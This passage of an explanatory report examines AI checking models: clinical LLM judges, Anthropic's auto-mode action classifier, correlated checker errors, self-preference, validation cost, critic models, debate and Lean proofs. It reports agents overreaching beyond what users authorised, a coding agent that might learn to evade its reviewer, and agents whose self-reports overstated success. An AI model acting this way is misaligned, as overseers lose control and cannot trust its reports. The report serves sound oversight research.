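| Total | 913 | 372 | 1,285 |

The judge caught 90% of the errors and wrongly rejected about 5% of the correct responses. If physicians had read only the 372 responses it rejected, they would have read 71% less and missed 35 errors. With a better assistant, a larger share of the rejected responses would be correct, so physicians would waste more of their reading. If only 2% of responses were wrong, the same rates would give about 18 correct alarms and 53 false ones per 1,000 responses.

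In half of the 50 false alarms, the judge considered the response incomplete or not specific enough. In ten, the response sent the patient to emergency services without properly addressing their question. The judge applied a stricter standard than the physicians in these cases, which a hospital might want. Collaco and colleagues did not analyse the 35 missed errors in the same detail, although those matter more for safety. The assistant and the judge also ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share blind spots.

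Specific criteria are probably the main reason for the closer agreement, but the studies differed in other ways too. The Mayo judge had clinical guidance to compare answers with, and it evaluated one assistant in one hospital system. Broad criteria also don't always prevent agreement. Williams and colleagues also cite MedHELM, a set of medical tests in which juries reached human-equivalent results using just three broad criteria (accuracy, completeness and clarity).

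Better evidence comes from studies that changed the instructions but kept the task the same. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom et al., 2026), a review of LLM judges in health care, describes one in which GPT-4o scored medical answers from 0 to 3. Its average error compared with a human reviewer was 1.20 points with the first instructions, 0.94 after the researchers added examples and 0.62 after they added scoring guidelines. In another study, detailed guidelines improved the correlation between models' and people's ratings of online psychotherapy sessions by about 24%.

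### A gate for a coding agent's actions

Claude Code's auto mode uses a checking model, a classifier, as a gate. The classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 human testers did.

Anthropic exempts actions that can do little harm, such as reading files or editing files within the user's project, where the user can review the changes. Most other actions, including running commands and using outside services, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something the user never asked for. More than twenty rules describe what to block, including permanent deletion of data and changes that make the system harder to monitor. Other rules cover how to decide whether the user authorised an action.

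Anthropic also tested other inputs to the classifier, which did worse when it received the agent's explanations and the results of its earlier actions. When it received only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The check has two stages. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it approves, the action goes ahead. If it objects, it considers the same information again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second verdict decides. The second stage can therefore remove false alarms, but it can't catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed, and it sometimes approves ones that the first stage rightly stopped. Anthropic's results from March 2026 show this trade-off between false alarms and misses.

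| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' use | Sound actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send out confidential data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In 10,000 sound actions, the second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40. The rest usually do little harm, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. A false alarm would do more harm in a clinic if the blocked plan left a child waiting for an antibiotic.

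An agent overreaches when it tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. For example, a user asks it to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on her own computer, and it deletes the copies on a shared server. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

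Each miss rate applies only to the kind of danger in its test set. Sending a confidential file to an outside server is often recognisable from the action itself, but whether an action is overreach depends on what the user meant, which may not be clear from their messages. If real use contained equal numbers of both, the classifier would miss about 11% of dangerous actions. A different mix would change that figure even if the classifier stayed the same.

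The 17% miss rate is also imprecise, since it comes from about nine misses in 52 actions and is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later, so the set contains no overreach that everybody overlooked. Anthropic also used this test set to adjust the first stage and compare designs, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new cases.

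The 0.4% false alarm rate comes from Anthropic's own employees. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the user is working in, and each organisation has to list its other trusted servers and services. A company that hasn't listed them could have many more legitimate actions blocked.

Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for users who read every request carefully. It is a large improvement for those who would otherwise let the agent act without any check, because it stops 83% of overreaching actions.

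### Judging research proposals

The classifier has rules to apply, but choosing between two research proposals requires predicting which project will teach people more, and experts often disagree about that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such choices in AI safety research. Models that could do so might help researchers sort through far more ideas than they have time to read.

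The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to questions about AI safety. Ten people with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, reviewers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different expectations about whether a technique would work or different views of what makes research valuable.

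To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a reviewer held with strong confidence after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the preferences, and the worst with about 41%. Guessing on 92 pairs would often score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance on the pairs where people had the clearest preferences.

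Baig and colleagues found two weaknesses. When they reversed the order of two proposals, some models' estimated probability that the first was better changed by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

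More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Giving models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' written justifications suggest that they often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular reviewer liked.

A model can be strong in general and still judge proposals badly. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Similarly, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

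The human preferences in TASTE are an uncertain standard because reviewers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. A model could therefore disagree with the researchers and be right. But a laboratory that wanted a substitute for its researchers' judgment would have little reason to use these models.

### Which tasks suit a checking model

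A checking model is most reliable when the criterion is explicit and the text it receives contains the evidence needed to apply it. Genovese and colleagues describe a small study in which a model looked for contradictions in 40 medical notes. Its agreement with human reviewers, on a scale where 0 is chance, was 1.00 for contradictions about the patient's gender, 0.79 for age and 0.32 for body parts. Two different ages in one note plainly conflict, but deciding whether "leg pain" conflicts with a later mention of the hip takes some interpretation.

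VeriFact compares statements in hospital summaries with the patient's record. It agreed with clinicians on 92.7% of sentences, but it often marked statements written by clinicians as unsupported because the clinicians knew things that weren't in the record. A checking model at the rural clinic would have the same problem with anything the nurse knew but hadn't written down.

People also need to agree on what counts as an error. Otherwise a developer has no stable standard to build into the criteria and can't tell from a low score whether the model or the standard is at fault. The Mayo physicians could settle whether an answer followed approved guidance, but the AI safety researchers at first agreed with each other at a rate near chance.

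When errors are rare, a checker can have high average accuracy and still miss them. In another study that Genovese and colleagues review, five models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. They agreed with clinicians about 97% of the time on whether an answer was biased, but only 70% on how much harm it could do and 68% on whether it left something out. Because serious problems were rare, a model that never reported bias might also have scored close to 97%. The researchers ran a more informative test by writing 35 plausible answers that contradicted medical consensus. The models caught nearly all of them.

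An ordinary program is cheaper and more predictable than a language model for comparing a dose in a care plan with a table. A language model is more useful for explicit checks that require reading, such as whether the plan prescribes penicillin although the nurse's notes mention a rash after an earlier course. The nurse can identify a false alarm by rereading her notes, which takes a minute. The same model is poorly suited to judging whether a tired 60-year-old needs an urgent referral, because clinicians may disagree and the deciding fact may be missing from the notes, so the physician's four hours on Tuesday are better spent on plans like that one.

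## Shared errors and the cost of validating a checking model

If a clinic's checking model misses one error in ten, an obvious remedy is to add a second model. How much that helps depends on how often the two models miss the same errors. Checkers have correlated errors if they go wrong on the same items more often than they would by chance.

### How much a second checker adds

Let *m* be the miss rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that a checker passes, and suppose it is the same for both checkers. If their misses are independent, both miss an error with probability *m*². If they always miss the same errors, that probability is *m*. The correlation *r* places a real pair between these extremes, with 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. The distance between the extremes is *m* − *m*², or *m*(1 − *m*), so

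joint miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, they miss 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). In 1,000 care plans containing 50 errors, one checker would miss five on average, two independent checkers would miss 0.5, and two correlated checkers would miss almost three.

If either checker can stop a plan, the second one also adds false alarms. If each wrongly stops 5% of the 950 sound plans, false alarms rise from about 48 with one checker to 93 with two independent ones, or to 70 if the false alarms also correlate at 0.5. Either way, the second checker adds about ten false alarms for each extra error it stops, but a correlated checker stops fewer errors. Assuming independence is dangerous because a clinic might drop the physician's review based on a miss rate that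 is more than five times too low.

### How much language models' errors overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. The overlap can be greater in specialised fields. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

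A judge model tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they could not recognize a correct answer to a question they got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce. When they had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult exam questions, all nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% correct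 against 41%. Across 130 models, they also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

Recent models fit this pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The models averaged 92% correct, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives nearly the same ratio. At that correlation, two judges that each err on 8% of pairs would both err on 4.8% of them, about 7.5 times the 0.64% expected if their errors were independent.

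Two other studies offer comparisons. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by small models. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each correlation.

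| Checkers | Correlation of errors | Joint miss if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One small model, run twice | 0.91 | 9.2% |
| Two different small models | 0.59 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, in pairs | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Kohli's nine judges, in pairs | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues' five small open-weight judges, in pairs | 0.20 | 2.8% |

The last column is only illustrative, because the studies measured all kinds of errors and the correlation for misses alone could differ. But it suggests that running the same model again is nearly useless as a second check.

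Some items are hard for every model, which could explain part of the overlap in their errors. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among leading models barely changed. The cause makes little difference to a clinic, since an error that every checker misses still reaches the patient.

### Whether mixing model families helps

Choosing checkers from different companies helps only slightly. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The most closely correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

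Kohli converts the average correlation *r* between *n* judges into an effective number of independent judges, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*). Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9, because the best judges failed on the same hard items.

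The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar tasks, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since Kohli defined the right answer by a majority of 100 people and included many sentences on which those people disagreed. But the effective number was also about two on a test with clear right answers.

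A panel can still be useful to a clinic that doesn't know which judge is best, because panels tend to beat their average member. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% when it was not, so a split vote is a good reason to send a plan to the physician. However, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, an error that all the checkers share may leave no contradiction to detect.

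Counting correlated votes as separate evidence can also make one AI system look better than another when the data don't support that conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of answers, each judged by ten models. In up to 28% of the samples, a test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

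Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent, but the weak models err more often. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. The leading models erred on about 11% of pairs and the small ones on 34%. Adapting the formula for unequal error rates gives an estimate that a strong and a weak judge would both err on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 5.3% for two strong ones. For that small gain, the clinic would have to deal with a second judge that is wrong about a third of the time.

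People can also provide an independent check if they catch enough errors. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the testers' misses had a correlation of only about 0.09 with the classifier's, but the testers caught too few commands to add much. A more promising second check uses evidence the first one lacks, such as a rapid malaria test or a question to the nurse who saw the patient.

### Models judging their own answers

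A clinic might use one model both to draft plans and to check them, since it already pays for that model. Besides repeating its own mistakes, the model may favour its own way of writing. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own work. In research tasks they preferred their own output to better human work, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

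*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured models' preference for their own answers to medical questions. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because all eight models ranked the same answers, a model could not appear biased merely by writing good ones.

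On a subset of 200 questions, hiding the names did not reduce the preference, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. The preference was smaller in simulated consultations, at 0.5 to 0.6 places.

Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show which rankings were right. One model might have judged its own answers correctly while the others underrated them. That can't be true of all eight models, because the average rank of their answers would then be about 3.4, and the average rank in a list of eight is always 4.5.

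Other studies find less bias or none. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after accounting for output quality, although the judges varied widely. In the Rwandan study by Williams and colleagues, Gemini had 1.66 times the odds of giving a higher score to answers from its own model family. MedGemma had 0.79 times the odds, so it tended to score its own family lower. The clinicians' preference for human-written answers was stronger than any model's preference for its own family.

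Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure bias. A judge is most likely to prefer its own wrong answer on a hard question, where it might be just as likely to prefer another model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore subtracts the rate at which the judge prefers a similarly wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the remainder as self-preference. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could worsen it.

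Using a checker from another family is an easy precaution against self-preference. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favoured the two answers from their own family by 1.27 places, so switching to a different model from the same company may not be enough.

### How many expert labels a validation needs

Measuring how often any checker misses errors requires experts to say which outputs are wrong. Suppose a health ministry wants to be 95% confident that a checker's miss rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the checker would catch all of *n* errors with probability 0.99 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. The ministry therefore needs the checker to catch about 300 confirmed errors without a miss. If the checker misses one, the number of confirmed errors needed rises to about 470, and if it misses two, to about 630.

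Experts have to read many sound outputs to find those errors. If 5% of outputs are wrong, finding 300 errors means reading about 6,000 outputs. That takes 1,000 hours at ten minutes each and costs about $55,000 at the Rwandan study's $9.17 per rating. The physician with four hours a week would need almost five years. If the drafting model improves until only 0.5% of its outputs are wrong, the same test requires reading 60,000 outputs, which takes 10,000 hours.

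Even a checker with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would probably fail, because it would have only a 22% chance of catching all 300 errors.

A ministry can reduce the work by accepting a weaker guarantee. To show that the checker misses fewer than 5% of errors, it must catch 59 errors without missing one, which requires experts to review roughly 1,200 outputs over 200 hours. Alternatively, experts could spend 50 hours auditing 300 randomly chosen plans that the checker approved. If they found no errors, they could conclude with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of approved plans are wrong. But if 5% of all drafts are wrong, the checker could still be missing almost a fifth of the errors.

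Seeding errors would avoid the search for them, but the validation would cover only the kinds of error that someone seeded. Sharing the work between clinics is more useful. If 500 clinics use the same models, language and treatment guidelines, 1,000 hours of validation comes to two hours per clinic.

### Combining expert and model labels

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few expert labels with many model labels. The model labels all the outputs, an expert labels a random sample, and their difference on that sample corrects the model's average:

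estimate = model's average on the other outputs + average of (expert label − model label) on the sample.

Suppose the checking model flags 6.4% of 9,500 care plans as wrong. The physician reads another 500, chosen at random, and finds 27 wrong (5.4%), while the model flags 35 of the same 500 (7.0%). The model overstates the error rate by 1.6 percentage points on this sample, and subtracting that from 6.4% gives a corrected estimate of 4.8% for the 9,500 plans.

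The saving depends on how closely the model's labels match the physician's. If 5% of plans are wrong and the model catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of sound plans, the combined estimate has a margin of error of about ±1.4 percentage points. The physician's 500 labels alone would give ±1.9 points, and she would have to read about 880 plans to reach ±1.4. The method saves her from reading about 380 plans, or 63 hours of work at ten minutes each. If the model flagged 5% of sound plans, this simple version would do slightly worse than her labels alone. More refined versions give noisy model labels less weight and can still save some work.

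Kohli reports a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

The method assumes that the expert's labels are right and that her sample is representative of all the outputs. If the physician reads only plans that look odd, the correction will be wrong unless the calculation accounts for how she chose them. The same version of the checking model also has to label both sets.

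Prediction-powered inference works well for averages, such as the drafting model's error rate, but does little to reduce the 6,000 labels needed to validate the checker. The checker labels every error it misses as sound, so its labels can't show where those errors are. A second model's labels could help only if that model catches errors the checker misses.

### When a validation expires

A validation applies only to the models, language and patients it covered. The three leading judges averaged 92% in the first test by Hossain and colleagues but only 71% on another dataset, which concerned the safety of answers. A ministry that had validated them on the first dataset would have badly overestimated their performance on the second.

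Replacing the drafting model can raise the miss rate even if the checker stays the same, because the new model may make more of the mistakes that the checker also makes. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it evaluates. Updating the checker also changes which mistakes the two models share. Changing the language can matter as much, since most of the Rwandan judges' ratings differed more from the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda.

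A change in patients can be harder to notice than a change to a model. Suppose a checker misses 2% of dosing errors and 20% of wrong diagnoses. If 90% of errors are dosing errors and the rest are wrong diagnoses, it misses 3.8% of errors overall. If an outbreak of an unfamiliar disease raises the share of wrong diagnoses to half, the miss rate rises to 11%, although neither model has changed. A model may also behave differently when its input suggests a test, so validation results may not hold in ordinary use.

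If only the checker changes, the ministry can test the new version cheaply by running it on the stored outputs and reusing the experts' labels. Checking 6,000 outputs would cost about $700 at the rate of roughly 12 cents per answer that Claude cost in Rwanda. The stored outputs have to stay secret, or developers could tune a checker to do well on them.

A new drafting model produces new outputs, which need new expert labels. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, repeating the full validation each time would take 2,000 hours a year, or one physician working full time.

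## Tools that help a less expert person to check

A clinic that can't afford to validate a checking model can leave the decision with its own staff and give them better tools. These include clearer displays of the AI system's work, models that point out possible errors, and tests that settle part of the question. A tool helps if the reviewer catches more errors without too many extra false alarms, or catches the same share in less time. A tool may make little difference even if it sounds certain to help, as can happen with having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. A tool that only makes the reviewer more confident does harm, because she sees less reason to ask someone else.

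### Displaying an agent's work

AI agents that carry out tasks on the web leave a long record of pages, actions and explanations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

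In the first study, participants gave the agent three set tasks and could step in while it worked. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect tuna recipes and ten of 12 to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Participants also found the record long and repetitive.

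The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, and a cited summary linked its text to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a museum member would bring no guests.

| Display | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time |
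|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is uncertain because each display was tested on different tasks, with only about 23 judgments of wrong answers per display. Participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a flowchart of the plan would not show that mistake.

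For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record and compared this new display with the original one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new display (37 of 48 judgments) and 73% with the old one (35 of 48). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so accuracy improved only because they mistakenly rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one. They also caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were more confident when they missed an error, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

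The green check marks in the new display may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers made the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if that account wrongly listed it as met. A green mark beside "allergies checked" in a care plan would be similarly misleading if it were based only on the drafting model's own account.

Showing evidence instead of verdicts may work better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested an assistant that helps people check facts in AI output. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. In the clinic, the software could show the child's recorded weight and the relevant line of the dosing table beside the dose. Evidence isn't a complete remedy, though. In an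 experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), online research made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were wrong.

### Models that criticise

A critic model receives a question and an answer and writes comments on the passages it disputes. The reviewer decides which comments are right. This turns an open search for errors into a list of specific questions, which helps if the reviewer can answer them. A nurse can quickly confirm a comment that her notes mention a rash after penicillin, but she may have no way to assess a comment that the symptoms suggest lymphoma.

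In an early test at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to review AI-written programs (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described each one, so they knew which bugs a good review should include. They then ranked competing reviews, and the training rewarded CriticGPT for the kind they preferred.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into programs than paid human reviewers did, though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints.

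A critic model can also help people find answers that need a second review. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged an answer and a person reconsidered it with the model's comments, the person found a substantial problem in 24% of cases. Second reviewers without CriticGPT found problems that serious in about 6% of the "flawless" answers. CriticGPT both selected suspicious answers and explained what might be wrong with them, and the comparison doesn't show how much each helped.

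### OpenAI's reviewer for its own code

OpenAI later made a code-reviewing model part of its daily work. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the model reviews every pull request (a proposed change to a shared program). It can read the rest of the program and run code, which helps it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms than when it sees only the change.

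The developers chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a noisy tool. They judge the value of a comment by

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves an engineer 60 minutes, checking any comment takes ten, and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment with a 30% chance of being correct then saves 4.5 minutes on average (18 − 10 − 3.5), while one with a 15% chance loses about five minutes. A clinic should show comments about a possible overdose even at lower probabilities than this, because missing an overdose is far worse than losing an hour. But if it shows too many false alarms, staff will learn to dismiss the comments, as they do drug-interaction alerts.

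Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. For changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, the figure is 46%. Many of the comments therefore seem useful, but these figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. OpenAI reports fewer cases of accepted code later needing a bug fix, but gives no figure.

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said people were already starting to rely on the reviewer this way. The reviewer and the coding agent also use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, and the agent could learn to write code that the reviewer doesn't flag.

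Checking a comment can be hard even for an expert. Trębacz described thinking a comment was wrong and learning only after an hour's work that it was right. Someone with less expertise, or with two minutes for each item, would probably have dismissed it.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that 46% of surveyed developers often worried that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower. Besides missing bugs, developers who over-rely on AI could lose other benefits of human review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that over 95% of AI agents' comments concerned defects or code improvements, while human reviewers also asked questions to understand the code, discussed testing and passed on knowledge.

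### Debate before a non-expert judge

A critic's comments can be wrong, and a non-expert may not be able to tell. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so the judge can recognise the better answer even if they could not find it alone. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time.

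*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging result. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters had the full story and argued for three rounds. Software checked the debaters' quotations against the story and marked whether each was genuine.

Later experiments used topics on which people already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technical developments. About half the participants started with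 a false general belief about their topic. Every question in the three studies had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Study | Accuracy without and with debate | Accuracy without and with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

Debate improved accuracy in all three studies, but the most recent result is modest. The percentages in Carro and colleagues' paper imply about 92 judges in the basic debate experiment, so the 95% interval for accuracy after debate is roughly 47% to 68%. Debate corrected false beliefs, but these judges may still have been no better than chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves added nothing.

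The debaters' access to evidence probably explains part of the difference between the studies. In Khan and colleagues' study, debaters could quote a text that the judges couldn't see, and the judges could trust the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a check, a debater could support a wrong answer by inventing a different story. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources to cite, while Carro and colleagues gave theirs no privileged information.

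Wrong arguments still persuaded judges some of the time. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when a single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer in only 49% of sessions. Debate protected judges better, overturning about 13% of initially correct answers among people with mainstream views, compared with 36% for a single adviser. When Khan and colleagues' judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

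Model judges, too, can be talked out of correct answers. Carro and colleagues had panels of three identical models discuss a debate. When one judge disagreed with the other two, it gave up a correct answer 26% of the time but a wrong one only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the dissenting judge gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones.

An AI system is usually right in ordinary use, so a reviewer has to do better than accepting all its answers. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people who answered questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct. They scored 55% alone and 71% after questioning the model. The model was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better to accept all its answers, assuming that wrongly accepting an answer is as bad as wrongly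 rejecting one. Reading the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it made participants more accurate when the model was wrong, but brought no significant benefit overall.

A clinic could still use debate to sort cases. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and they were right on 94% of those. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 in just over a quarter of judgments, and they were right in 75% of those. A clinical officer could act on her confident decisions and send the rest to the physician, provided the clinic had first measured how often the confident ones were right.

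Time also limits the use of debate. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, so debating all 120 care plans each week would take 22 hours. Debate is more practical for a few disputed decisions in those plans, such as whether to refer a tired 60-year-old urgently. Even then, neither debater can supply a fact that nobody recorded.

### Checking a proof by machine

Marking genuine quotations is a small mechanical check within a debate. In some fields, a mechanical check can settle most of the question without a debate. In a software example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, one model submitted work in every trial, but only 44% of its submissions passed an external check. A reviewer who relied on the model's own report would also have accepted the 56% that failed.

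Proof checkers such as Lean offer a stronger guarantee. A person or an AI system writes the proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the author or understand the argument.

This matters when an AI system produces a proof that few people can read. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Both proofs had Lean versions. The theorem concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. It means that as the grid grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial.

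The reviewer's task shrinks to checking that the formal statement matches what its author meant and that the proof doesn't rest on an extra assumption. If the definitions in a Lean version had accidentally allowed only additions, the kernel could have accepted a correct proof of a much easier theorem. A formula copied from a textbook may also not mean what it seems to, because Lean gives 0 when it subtracts 5 from 3 as natural numbers. For the second check, Lean can list the assumptions the proof uses.

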